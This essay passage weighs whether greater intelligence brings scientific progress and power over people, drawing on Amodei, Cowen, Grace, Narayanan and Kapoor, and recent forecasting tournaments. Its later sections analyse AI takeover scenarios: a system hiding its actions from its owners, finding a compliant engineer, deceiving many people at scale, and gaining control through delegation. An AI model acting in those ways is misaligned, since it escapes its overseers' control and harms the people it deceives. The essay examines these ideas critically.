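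Amodei's main evidence is that a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of the progress in biology. Biologists had known about the bacterial immune system behind CRISPR since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. The same people also tend to make several of these discoveries, which Amodei takes as a sign that skill matters more than lengthy experiments. The delay over CRISPR supports him, but the repeated success is weaker evidence because one discovery can make the next more likely, as in Denrell and Liu's model of luck.

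Amodei argues that many clinical trials are slow because the drugs barely work. When a drug's effect is half as large, a trial generally needs about four times as many patients to detect it, so much better drugs would need much smaller trials. Regulators approved the first mRNA COVID vaccines in nine months. Treatments for aging are harder to test. Amodei thinks AI could double the human lifespan within five to ten years, but he admits in a footnote that people might not know by then that it had. Kelly's point about calendar time still holds here, since nobody can show that a treatment lets people live to 150 until someone does, unless they rely on some earlier sign of aging.

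### How far can judgment replace experiments?

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this in AI research, where the experiments are computations. It used eight open-ended problems on subjects such as choosing the data for training a language model. To separate judgment from programming skill, the model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same second model always wrote and ran the code. Each attempt could use one powerful processor for up to 40 hours.

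Twenty-four human experts worked under the same limits, and Jaffe and Sherburn used the best human attempt at each problem as their standard. They calculated a "compute multiplier", the processor time the expert needed to reach a given score divided by the processor time the model needed. If the expert needed 40 hours and the model needed 20, the multiplier is 2.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At 2.3, a model needs about 17 hours of experiments to match what an expert achieves in 40. The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since. So better judgment can replace experiments, in this case more than half of them, as Kelly's critics expected. But the model still needs the other 17 hours, and the models' final results improved more slowly. Measured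 against the experts' results, they doubled about every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up.

In another test, models had to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments before seeing them. A scientist who could do this perfectly would never need to run an experiment, so the test comes close to measuring how far thinkism works. The naive method is to guess that the next score will be the same as the last. No method can be perfect, because repeating the same experiment gives a slightly different score each time. The best models have closed about half the gap between the naive guess and the best possible accuracy. If the trend continues, future models will close 90% of it by October 2030.

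Jaffe and Sherburn also made an earlier model, Opus 5.0, think for longer between experiments. It became 1.38 times as efficient and cost 53% more to run, but the confidence interval for the efficiency figure runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the extra thinking may not have helped.

AI research of this kind is close to a best case for thinking, because scoring a result usually took less than ten minutes and the models had a clear measure of progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld that measure on four of the problems, the multipliers of two models fell by about half, but with so few problems, that could be due to chance. Experiments in biology are usually slower, and their measures of success less reliable.

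None of the 540 model submissions that were classified contained a component new to the literature, but the human experts invented nothing either. Forty hours on one processor may leave little room for invention, so the test can't show whether models lack originality.

It also leaves out the choice of what to study. Hall and Myers (2026) report in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to choose better questions. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models which of two proposals for AI safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 77% for agreement among the researchers themselves. The researchers could be wrong about which proposals would succeed, but these results suggest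 that current models are better at working on a question than at finding a good one.

The multiplier's rapid growth matters for the intelligence explosion because choosing better experiments would speed up the development of the next model. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into an existing forecasting model, the probability that improving judgment alone would cause a runaway rose from 51% to 88%. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that what happens on one processor also happens at the scale of a leading laboratory. Amodei also expects AI to help build better AI, but he thinks it will affect the rest of science less than people imagine, because a smarter machine would run into the same five limits.

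### Too easy or too hard

More intelligence can also fail to help when there is nothing to wait for. Hanania argues in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* that most problems are either too easy or too hard for extra intelligence to matter. The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to Bostrom's example of a machine that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Once somebody understands that 5 × 5 = 25, being smarter doesn't help them understand it better. Bringing democracy to China is an example of a problem that is too hard. A person with an IQ of 120 will probably say something more sensible about it than someone with an IQ of 80, but Hanania doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much. He thinks people are obsessed with the narrow band of tasks that some humans can do and others can't, such as writing a great novel.

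Hanania calls himself a complete novice on AI and says he has low confidence in his view. He partly sees a gap in his argument. There are infinitely many easy problems and infinitely many hard ones, so nobody can show by counting that the band between them is small. A superintelligence also wouldn't need to be good at most problems, only at some important ones. Which problems fall in the band also depends on who is trying to solve them. For 87 years the Jacobian conjecture looked too hard for intelligence to make a difference, and then an AI disproved it. A problem nobody has been able to solve may be impossible, or it may need somewhat more ability than anyone has, and people often can't tell which until something solves it.

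In a chaotic system, such as the weather, small errors in measurement grow exponentially. If an error doubles every two days, someone who measures the starting conditions twice as accurately can forecast two days further ahead. Measuring them a thousand times as accurately adds only about 20 days, because a thousand is about ten doublings. Each further increase in effort gains less than the one before, and greater intelligence doesn't change that. Amodei accepts this limit, and Hanania suspects that human societies are at least as hard to model. But an engineer can build a house that withstands a storm without being able to forecast the storm a month ahead.

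### Is there a ceiling?

Chollet claims that intelligence has an upper bound. Like ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI*, he defines intelligence as how efficiently someone learns new skills on unfamiliar tasks. In posts from March 2026 that Noahpinion quotes, he calls it a "conversion ratio" from experience into skill. On this view, adding intelligence is more like making a ball rounder than making a tower taller, and at some point further improvement is marginal. He doesn't think smart humans have quite reached that point. He grants that machines have other advantages, including speed and perfect memory, but says that people can mostly get these from tools.

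In *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Towell accepts that the bound exists but thinks people are near it only for the kinds of problem their ancestors faced. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no learning method is best for every possible problem. The theorem proves less than he wants, because it averages over all conceivable problems, including ones with no pattern to learn, and real-world problems may be much easier to learn.

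Towell's other argument is better. People can hold only about seven things in mind at once. A notebook can store 500 variables, but its owner still has to think about them a few at a time and may miss a pattern that involves all of them. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts a protein's shape from the interactions of all its parts, and Towell notes that people had failed at this for decades, even with supercomputers. AlphaFold's success is good evidence that tools don't give people all of a machine's abilities. It also partly supports Kelly, because AlphaFold learned from many thousands of protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring.

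Even if Chollet is right, a machine limited in efficiency could still achieve more by using more resources. Engines have a maximum efficiency too, but a ship's engine does far more work than a lawnmower's because it burns more fuel. A machine that learned no more efficiently than a clever person could still know much more if it had a thousand times the experience. His claim is about intelligence in a narrow sense, so someone who fears a machine's ability to reach its goals could accept the claim and remain just as afraid.

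Showing that a limit exists is also easier than showing where it is. Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* that self-improvement must eventually stop. In his example, a programmer cuts the time a browser takes to fetch a page from ten seconds to one, and then to a tenth of a second, but no later improvement can make the page arrive before the user asks for it. That is true, but the browser becomes a hundred times as fast before it nears the limit.

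### The rest of the economy

In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen assumes that AI will become about as capable as people in the field expect, but he doubts that the economy can make full use of it. If AI produces ten times as many good ideas for drugs, he argues, how fast American regulators approve drugs will matter more than how fast anyone discovers them. Other bottlenecks include a shortage of energy and employees who dislike AI.

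Cowen's first argument concerns what economists call cost disease. When some industries become much more productive, their products get cheaper and the slow industries take up a growing share of the economy. Suppose AI did a fifth of all work for free, and people still wanted every product in the same proportions. The workers it replaced could move to the other four fifths, and total output would rise by a quarter. After that, making the AI smarter would add nothing unless it could also take over some of the remaining work. If AI could do four fifths of the work, output could rise fivefold, so the gain depends heavily on how much work AI can't do. Cowen thinks much of that work is in government and in sectors that depend on government money.

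He also uses the O-ring model, named after the faulty seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*, in which one weak part can ruin the whole. If a machine does nine steps of a job perfectly and a person gets the tenth right 60% of the time, the job succeeds 60% of the time, however smart the machine becomes. Cowen expects people to be the weak part soon. The model is a good reason to expect disappointing results when offices simply add AI to their staff's existing work. It is an equally good reason for employers to remove people from the process altogether, which is how Patel expects automated firms to win.

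He adds that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, which suggests to him that more intelligence wouldn't raise productivity dramatically. This is his weakest argument, because wages leave out the benefits a person's work brings to others, and the data cover only the human range of intelligence.

Cowen guesses that AI will add half a percentage point a year to economic growth. He notes that American growth has rarely strayed far from 2% a year, even as electricity and other technologies arrived, though he can't explain why. He says the world would be very different after a few decades of the extra growth. After 30 years, an economy growing at 2.5% a year would be about 16% larger than one growing at 2% (2.1 times its starting size instead of 1.8). Amodei's forecast for biology is far more dramatic, but it is closer to Cowen's than it looks, because a decade that cured most cancers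 would be extraordinary even if it hardly changed the measured size of the economy.

### Mathematics and the payroll

By the summer of 2026, AI had disproved the Jacobian conjecture and, according to Noah Smith's blog Noahpinion, solved a major open question in quantum cryptography. Smith describes the puzzles left by the mathematician Paul Erdős as almost child's play for the best models. Terence Tao, whom Smith calls the greatest living mathematician, used AI to help him understand the disproof of the conjecture. Meanwhile, Smith found productivity growth robust but not amazing and saw no significant disruption to employment. People were staying in their jobs longer. Long-distance trucking, which many had expected AI to wipe out first, employed slightly more people than ten years earlier.

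Machines became smarter than people at the purest kind of thinking, and most people's working lives went on as before. Critics of thinkism can say that they predicted this, that Kelly was right about the day after machines surpassed us, and that the scenario he mocked, in which nanotechnology is delivered by FedEx, now looks even less plausible.

People who expect great things from intelligence can point to the same facts. Mathematics is the field in which almost nothing limits thought, since a proof needs no experiment. The investor Clifford Sosin, whom Noahpinion quotes, says that reasoning fills in the gaps between known facts but doesn't produce new ones, and mathematicians rarely need new ones. In the one field where intelligence faced so few limits, it went well beyond the best humans within a few years. If it hasn't transformed trucking, that may only show that trucks, roads and insurance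 take longer to change. Cowen himself notes that electricity arguably took up to 40 years to spread through the economy.

So the contrast is strong evidence against an overnight transformation, but it doesn't yet show whether Cowen or Amodei is right. An extra half a percentage point of growth would be hard to distinguish from ordinary ups and downs over a year or two, and Amodei's forecast covers the five to ten years after a sufficiently powerful AI appears. If AI keeps improving into the 2030s and medicine still advances at its old pace, Amodei will have been wrong about how well intelligence gets around obstacles.

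Smith thinks the focus on mathematics is a mistake in any case. Even if individual intelligence levels off near the human maximum, he expects machines to gain from copying, speed and handling data. A company can add machine minds by building another data center, while the number of human minds depends on a falling birth rate. He compares this to finding a way to make more land in the middle of any city.

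Smith's best example of speed and data involves the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors for the machines that print computer chips. If one of these mirrors were the size of Germany, its highest bump would be a millimeter tall. According to Noahpinion, nobody knows exactly how Zeiss does it, because the method consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees, many of whom use them without noticing. China's refiners of rare earths, a group of metals that are hard to separate, have spent four decades building up similar tricks. Smith suggests that American refiners could find improvements much faster by filling their plants with sensors and letting AI propose many small changes and keep the ones that work.

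He also suspects that nature contains what he calls "cloud laws", regularities too complicated for people to grasp but not for machines. His example is language, which linguists never reduced to simple rules but which AI systems now use fluently. It is only one example, and an unusually favorable one, because people had already written an enormous amount of text for the machines to learn from, while nobody has a comparable record of how plasma behaves.

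Smith presents all this as an alternative to greater intelligence, but speed, memory and numbers are part of intelligence if the word means the ability to reach goals. His examples are also subject to the limits that Kelly and Cowen describe. A million copies of a brilliant chemist would still have to try each change in a real refinery, and many of the changes would fail. Before that, the refinery's employees would have to agree to wear the smart glasses and gloves that record their tricks, and some would worry about losing their jobs afterward.

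## Does greater intelligence bring power over people?

Most predictions of an AI takeover depend heavily on intelligence bringing power over people, because the AI has to foresee what people will do and get them to do what it wants. An AI could cure cancer without any special skill at handling people. Refinery workers could slow an AI down by refusing to wear smart glasses, but people would resist much harder if they caught an AI trying to take control of the world.

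### Friction

In his essay for The New Atlantis, Elkus compares the imagined machine with Vladimir Putin before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin planned the war largely alone and in secret, sidelining his policy and military advisers. He needed to know how Ukrainians would respond, who would collaborate, and whether his secret services could stir up unrest. According to Elkus, everyone from informants to senior officers told their superiors what they wanted to hear, and nobody had the power to contradict Putin.

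Elkus uses "friction" to mean obstacles such as false information, machines that break down and, above all, other people with interests of their own. He complains that in stories of AI takeover only the humans encounter friction, although the AI depends on people for everything it does.

Putin is a doubtful example of the limits of intelligence, because his officials had reason to fear him. A machine without power would attract fewer flatterers, and it could check one informant against thousands of other sources. American officials would have been a better example for Elkus's argument. They had no stake in a Russian victory and foresaw the invasion, yet many expected Kyiv to fall within days.

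Elkus gives other examples of people who thwarted a better-informed planner. Uber and Lyft drivers colluded to make the companies' software raise fares. During the Covid-19 pandemic, American public health agencies and their allies in universities and charities had far more expertise than any citizen but still failed to get much of the public to wear masks.

The drivers faced software that presumably didn't understand what they were doing, so their case is weak evidence about a machine that would. The mask case is better evidence, since the experts understood the problem and had every chance to explain it. But health officials needed most of the population to cooperate. A machine might need only a few people, such as an engineer with the right password, and it could keep trying until it found them. In the scenario that Elkus retells, the machine wins even though some of its targets refuse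 to help.

### Plans that run for years

Elkus notes that people would have deceptive machines of their own. The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman build their case on a similar point in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (2022). They distinguish work that others can judge as soon as it is finished, such as software or a bridge design, from strategies that nobody can judge until they have run for years. They accept that AI will become superb at the first kind of work, and that someone may build an AI that pursues long-term goals. But its opponents would be people with AIs as engineers and advisers, and Barak and Edelman ask how much better at strategy it would be than those people.

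Barak and Edelman argue that greater intelligence brings little power over people, because large societies are chaotic, like the weather, and beyond some point the most sophisticated forecaster does no better than a simple rule of thumb. A chess program may base a queen sacrifice on an enormous tree of moves and replies. They doubt that such plans would work in business or politics, where unforeseen events would soon rule out most of the branches. They also think a company's board would be reluctant to follow a strategy that nobody could explain to it.

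Barak and Edelman cite the Swedish army's test scores. Heads of companies with at least 250 employees averaged 6.7 on its nine-point scale, members of parliament 6.4 and mayors 6.2. Doctors averaged 7.4, although the company heads earned three times as much. Barak and Edelman infer that jobs with longer horizons depend less on the skills the army tested. But the averages only show who gets each job. Medical schools select students by their grades, and voters don't choose mayors that way, so doctors could outscore mayors even if cleverness were more useful to a mayor.

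The argument from chaos is better, but it covers only part of strategy. Someone who can't see far ahead can still notice changes sooner than an opponent and revise their plans more often. A small advantage may also be enough to win a contest, as in chess, where the slightly better player will win most games even if both are far from perfect. Diminishing returns in accuracy therefore needn't mean diminishing returns in victories, especially if the two sides meet many times.

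### From intelligence to power

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, went through the usual argument for AI catastrophe and listed its gaps. Grace runs AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, and thinks the danger is a reasonable concern. Several of the gaps she listed are in the argument's step from being intelligent to having power.

The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the help of the mathematician John von Neumann. We should expect an AI somewhat smarter than von Neumann to contribute a great deal to one research project, but not to invent weapons that outclass those of a whole society. Grace thinks what matters is how much thinking AI systems do in total, how much of it serves their own goals, and how much of that goes into seizing power. AI systems that did a million civilizations' worth of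 thinking could probably take over the world.

Much of a person's power also comes from what society lets them do. People can own property, vote, sign contracts and hold office. An AI might do brilliant work and have none of these rights, and its wages would go to its owner. Employers would also have reason to hesitate to use an AI, because they can't be sure of its goals. They may prefer a person with good software who does the job nearly as well.

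Grace also asks how much room for improvement there is above the human level, which she calls headroom. Tic-tac-toe has none, because no machine can beat a competent person at it. She guesses that most tasks that matter have plenty of headroom, but in some of them an opponent could cancel the gain. If advertisements became much better, customers would soon become much warier, and a superb AI prosecutor would face a superb AI defense lawyer.

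Grace then addresses the objection that people are too alike for comparisons among them to be informative. In chess, the best and worst human players are about 2,000 points apart on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. The gap between an amateur and someone who moves at random is somewhere between 400 and 2,800 points. By this measure the human range is wide, and programs took from the 1950s to 1997 to cross it. So if intelligence overwhelmed every other advantage, we should see signs of this among people, and Grace points out that Mensa, the society for people with high IQs, "isn't a major force in the world." Chess may be unusual, however, since AI crossed much of the human range in mathematics in a few years.

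These gaps do not rule out an AI gaining power. Grace describes them as holes that somebody might fill, and some depend on choices that people can reverse. Companies can give AI systems bank accounts and permission to act. Grace also imagines persuasive machines winning rights by presenting themselves as an oppressed minority.

### Two predictions

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor turned this kind of doubt into testable predictions. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but think people can prevent capable systems from acquiring dangerous power. They also think people are already close to the limit of what is possible at some important tasks. They predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly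 if the humans work in teams with simple automated tools. They predict the same for persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

Their reason is that both tasks have a high "irreducible error", which no forecaster or persuader can remove because the events are partly random. Forecasters often use the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability someone gave and what happened, counting 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. A lower score is better. Suppose an event has a probability *p*, given everything anyone could know today, and a forecaster says *q*. The expected score is then *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². Skill can reduce only the second term. If *p* is 0.7, a perfect forecaster says 0.7 and has an expected score of 0.21, only 0.01 better than that of someone who says 0.8.

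The formula doesn't show how close people are to the limit, because nobody can observe *p*. It also doesn't show that *p* depends on what a forecaster can find out. A coup may look like bad luck to newspaper readers, but not to the colonels planning it. A machine that read more, or read private messages, could reduce some of the error that now seems irreducible.

### Forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests how well AI systems predict events that haven't happened yet. Some of its questions come from statistics on subjects such as armed conflict, the economy and share prices, and others come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. If the trend at the time continued, models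 would match superforecasters in late 2026.

They were slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer distinguish several systems from the superforecasters. The best came from Cassi AI, and for the first time a system ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. A test for a difference in accuracy between Cassi's system and the superforecasters gave a p-value of 0.41, so the observed difference could easily be due to chance, though this doesn't prove they are equally accurate.

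The superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions for ForecastBench in 2024, and the institute estimates how they would have done on later questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the comparison sets AI systems against old human forecasts. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result, but the institute admits that its estimate gets less reliable with time and planned a new round of human forecasts for the fall.

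The market questions are also a problem, because forecasters see the current market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, found that by 11 August, 442 forecasters had done worse than the price and none had reliably done better. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest. Parity on these questions may therefore mean only that both sides had learned to stay close to the market price.

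Tournaments on the forecasting website Metaculus make a fairer comparison, because people and machines answer the same new questions during the same period. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes one that ran from January to April 2026. Ten professional forecasters with excellent records answered 99 questions. They had three days per question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. They competed against the ten forecasting programs, or bots, that had done best on a separate set of questions. The score for each yes-or-no question is 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), where both probabilities are for the outcome that occurred. A negative score means the professionals did better.

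In the second quarter of 2025, soon after Narayanan and Kapoor made their prediction, the bots averaged −20.03, roughly what they would score if they always gave the true outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. In spring 2026 they averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports an average of −0.26 for the following season, a gap of about a quarter of one percent, which is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

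Bots did well in Metaculus's open competition too. A bot came third in the spring Metaculus Cup, behind two people, according to Scott Alexander's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026). *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot leading the summer cup on 20 August. A cup has only about fifty questions, so luck strongly affects who wins.

As worded, the prediction that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people has held so far, since AI has only caught up with them. The Metaculus tournaments are a fairly good test of it because the professionals could work as a team. But many of the questions weren't geopolitical. They were about things like Tesla's deliveries or the price of gasoline, and bots may do better or worse on these than on elections. The professionals may also have used AI. *AI Forecasting in 2026* says that Metaculus's professionals use language models,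 and cites an experiment with 991 people in which an older model improved their accuracy by 24% to 28%. If people get better whenever their tools do, then, as Barak and Edelman expected, it may be hard for AI alone to get far ahead of people who use it.

But the bots closed nearly the whole gap in about a year, and that pace gives no reason to think they will stop at the human level. Alexander disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about most things, but says he has thought about this prediction longer than any of their others and has not found a decisive refutation. He expects the answer to be fairly clear by mid-2027.

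To steer events, a machine would have to forecast what people will do if it takes a particular step, not only what they are likely to do anyway. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that models did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to in November thought the models were still behind the best superforecasters.

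Working out cause and effect is harder still. A bad economy might help the opposition win an election and then continue after it, so the opposition's victory would predict a bad economy without causing one. To find out whether AI can tell the difference, the institute is using *Freeciv*, a computer game about building civilizations, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what follows, which they can't do with a real country.

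Foresight also brings less power than one might expect. Superforecasters are far better than most people at predicting elections and wars, but hardly any of them hold positions of power. They can tell a government that its plan will probably fail, but their warning has no effect unless the government listens.

### Persuasion

The man at Teslo's dinner expected AI to get past political obstacles by being able to talk people into anything. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tests of AI persuasion require too little of the people being persuaded. In one evaluation of frontier models that they discuss, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim. In other tests, participants were asked for something small, such as donating a £20 bonus to charity, and people already give to charity without AI persuading them. Such results are weak evidence of whether an AI could get a technician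 to sabotage a laboratory.

The researchers who ran the evaluation acknowledged that its tests were unlike real life and were only meant to measure what the models could do, so the results are not evidence for or against the prediction. Testing the prediction as worded would require participants with something serious to lose and trained human persuaders for the AI to beat. Researchers could hardly run a test with such high stakes, because it would involve trying to talk people into harming themselves.

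Barak and Edelman also doubt that AI will be superb at manipulating people. They say anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone, or a child out of a toy, knows how little an advantage in intelligence can help. The dog example has the same weakness as Cegłowski's cat example, since adults follow arguments, make bargains and believe lies that would mean nothing to an animal.

Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction doesn't specify whether deceiving people counts as persuading them to act against their interests. Swindlers deceive people in this way every day, usually by making them think they will gain. If that counts, the prediction is only that AI won't be much better at it than trained swindlers. Otherwise, the AI would have to get people to do something they knew would hurt them, which is much harder.

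A machine might not have to be more persuasive than a swindler, because it could approach many more people. Suppose that one person in 10,000 would fall for a particular lie. A swindler who tried it on 20 people a day would need about 500 days to find a victim, while a program that contacted a million people would find about a hundred. But any of the other 999,900 or so might report the program, which is the sort of friction that Elkus thinks the stories leave out.

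### Power without outwitting anyone

People who fear AI can accept most of this and still argue that a machine could become powerful without outwitting anyone. It could be cheap, fast and available in any quantity, and people could hand it one decision after another because that was convenient.

Forecasting already offers a small example. Alexander paid $8 for an AI forecast of how likely the rate of colds in America was to halve by 2040, and got an answer of 7% in five minutes. A human superforecaster gave him a similar estimate, 5% to 10%, but Alexander says that hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. He also met a founder who said that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. Alexander partly attributes such profits to diligence, since an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week. The founder didn't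 expect to repeat the result, because his AI had already taken the easy money and now had to compete with other people's AIs.

Alexander expects businesses to ask AI forecasters whether a new product will make money, and political consultants to ask which advertisement will win votes. If the advice is usually good, those who ignore it will lose money or votes. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pressure when a person has to approve every action an AI takes. They say the person either approves actions without checking them or loses business to a less careful competitor. They also observe that a human partner in chess can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

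They expect this pressure to meet resistance because badly controlled AI makes too many costly mistakes to be good business. They think companies will want to keep people in charge, and that more and more jobs will consist of specifying what AI should do and monitoring it. Their example is self-driving cars, where the cautious Waymo has outlasted two less careful competitors, Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit. There are many methods of control between approving everything and approving nothing, including audits, strict limits on what a system can access, and circuit breakers that shut it down when something goes wrong.

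Cars are a favorable case because crashes are difficult to hide. A system that rarely makes a visible mistake is a harder case. Its users have less and less reason to check it, and after some years they may have nobody left who could do the work without it. Barak and Edelman may be right that no sensible board would follow an AI chief executive blindly, but a board could end up in nearly the same position by approving many smaller arrangements that each saved money.

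However, people don't always accept the judgment of the machines they delegate to. Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, a cause his own movement has funded heavily. They put it at 1% and 2.2%, and he decided that the question was probably outside their competence. He admits that this is "a bad look" for someone who worries that other people won't trust the machines enough. Adding more machines doesn't always help, either. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots in the summer tournament scored −12.08 against the professionals, much worse than the ten best bots alone.

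A machine that makes many decisions doesn't necessarily have power either. A bank's software may approve a million loans, but if it follows the bank's policy and the bank can easily replace it, the power belongs to the bank. Grace makes a similar point about wages that go to an AI's owner. For delegation to end in a takeover, the systems would need goals that differ from their owners', and the owners would have to fail to notice or be unable to take the decisions back. Whether the goals differ has nothing to do with how intelligent the systems are. Intelligence might affect whether the owners keep control, since a clever system would be better at hiding what it was doing. But owners who had come to depend on a system might be unable to switch it off even if it was stupid.

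The reply is therefore a large concession to the critics. Anyone who used to argue that a superintelligence would win by foreseeing every move and talking its way past every guard, but who now argues that people will put it in charge, is no longer relying on extraordinary intelligence to explain its power. In the new version, the machine's power comes from its low price, its speed, its numbers and the trust of people who already have authority, which Patel also considers the main source of power. Intelligence still matters, because nobody delegates to a system that keeps getting things wrong, but the system only has to be good enough for people to rely on it.

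The critics object to the idea that being much better at thinking is enough to gain power over people. People who define intelligence as the ability to reach goals can reply that a machine that waits for people to promote it is still showing intelligence, because it is reaching its goals efficiently. But by that definition, so is an office worker who gets promoted because the boss likes him, and the critics never denied that such people get ahead. Even if the critics are right, people could still lose control of the future to machines no more intelligent than a human accountant, though they would probably have more time to notice it happening.

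## If the charge is true, does it weaken the arguments about AI?

Even if psychologists showed that clever people overrate intelligence because they are proud of their own, that alone wouldn't show whether an AI will cure cancer or seize power. A critic who draws a conclusion about AI from the believers' vanity also has to argue that a belief with a suspect origin deserves less trust, and philosophers disagree about when it does.

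### Lewis and the bank balance

Rejecting a belief merely because of where it came from is called the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of benzene's ring structure while dozing, when he saw a snake seize its own tail. He was right about the ring, even though dreams are an unreliable source of chemical theories.

In 1941 the writer C. S. Lewis described a more specific mistake, Bulverism, which is to assume that your opponents are wrong and explain how they came to be so silly. He named it after an imaginary man, Ezekiel Bulver, who at age five heard his father insist that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third. Bulver's mother replied, "Oh you say that because you are a man," and Bulver realized that he would never need to refute anybody. A reader's comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017) quotes Lewis's definition,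 in which Bulverism tries to show "that the other man has causes and not reasons" for his beliefs, while we have reasons for ours.

Lewis gave the example of a man who works through his accounts and concludes that he has a large balance at the bank. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to check his arithmetic, since studying his wishes can't settle it. If the arithmetic is wrong, his wishes may help explain the error.

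By this standard, most of the critics don't commit Bulverism, since they mention vanity only in passing. Rao comes closer, because he writes at length in his thread about the believers' self-regard but gives only one weak piece of evidence that they are wrong.

But Lewis's example is an easy case, because anyone can check a bank balance by adding up the accounts. There is not yet a comparable way to check claims about how powerful a superintelligence would be. If the man's accounts were lost and we had only his word for the balance, it would be sensible to ask whether he tends to be hopeful about money.

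### When a motive counts as evidence

The defensible form of the critics' argument is that if people would hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is weak evidence for it. Similarly, we can't learn the time from a stopped clock, because it shows the same time whatever the hour. The belief may still be true, just as the clock may happen to be right.

Worsnip, in *Suspiciously Convenient Beliefs and the Pathologies of (Epistemological) Ideal Theory*, describes Connor, a billionaire who has become convinced that income tax is theft. Connor is sincere, and his arguments are not stupid, but Worsnip thinks we should still be suspicious. When people come to believe what suits them, they usually do it by looking harder for evidence on one side, giving it too much weight and explaining away the rest, while feeling that they are following the argument where it leads. If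 Connor had reasoned without bias, it would be quite a coincidence that he ended up with the view that saves him the most money. The convenience of his belief is therefore some evidence of bias, and Worsnip concludes that Connor should be less confident in it, though he need not give it up.

The philosopher Roger White is more doubtful about this kind of argument. In *You just believe that because*, White (2010) points out that what explains a belief can also justify it. For example, he believes that a friend's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby is named Owen. In another of his examples, which Worsnip discusses, White would never have learned that David Hume was born in 1711 if he hadn't studied philosophy. His education has no bearing on when Hume was born, but that gives nobody a reason to doubt the date. Worsnip answers that studying philosophy is not a sign of biased reasoning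 about dates, whereas the convenience of a belief is a sign of bias.

The charge "You only think intelligence is powerful because you're a programmer" could describe either a bias or a source of evidence. A programmer may believe in the power of intelligence because the belief flatters him, or because he has spent twenty years seeing what clever people can do. Critics therefore have to show that the experience misleads people, not just that believers have had it.

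It's also unclear which belief about AI would be convenient. Believing that AI is dangerous suits someone who is paid to prevent the danger, but it is an unpleasant thing to believe about one's children's future. The founder of an AI company would presumably prefer AI to be powerful and safe. Connor's case is simpler, because a billionaire would obviously like lower taxes.

### How much is an endorsement worth?

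Some arithmetic with hypothetical numbers shows how much difference a bias should make. Before hearing what anyone else thinks, a reader gives a 20% chance to the thesis that a superintelligence could gain power over people who opposed it. The reader also assumes that the thesis's supporters would endorse it 60% of the time if it were true and 20% of the time if it were false.

If 20 of 100 theses like this one are true, and the supporters endorse 12 of the true ones and 16 of the false ones, then 12 of the 28 they endorse are true. Their endorsement therefore raises the chance that a thesis is true from 20% to about 43%.

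Supporters who overrate intelligence will endorse more false theses of this kind. If the bias raises the share of false theses they endorse from 20% to 40%, they will endorse 32 false theses along with the 12 true ones, and 12 out of 44 is about 27%. Their support then raises the chance that the thesis is true by 7 percentage points instead of 23. If they were so biased that they would endorse the thesis 60% of the time whether or not it was true, their support would not be evidence for it, and the chance would stay at 20%.

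However, the probability would not fall below 20% unless supporters were more likely to endorse the thesis when it was false than when it was true. Thinking an idea must be wrong because vain people like it is the mistake Lewis described.

The charge does more to weaken appeals to the number of brilliant people who are worried. With the unbiased figures, two supporters who decided independently would raise the chance to 69%. If they share a bias, the second may only be repeating the first one's mistake. In his reply to Cegłowski for MIRI, Gray said that the idea looks respectable even on the surface, and listed ten well-known AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever. All ten owe their standing to their intellects, so if the psychological claim is true, the list is weaker evidence than it looks.

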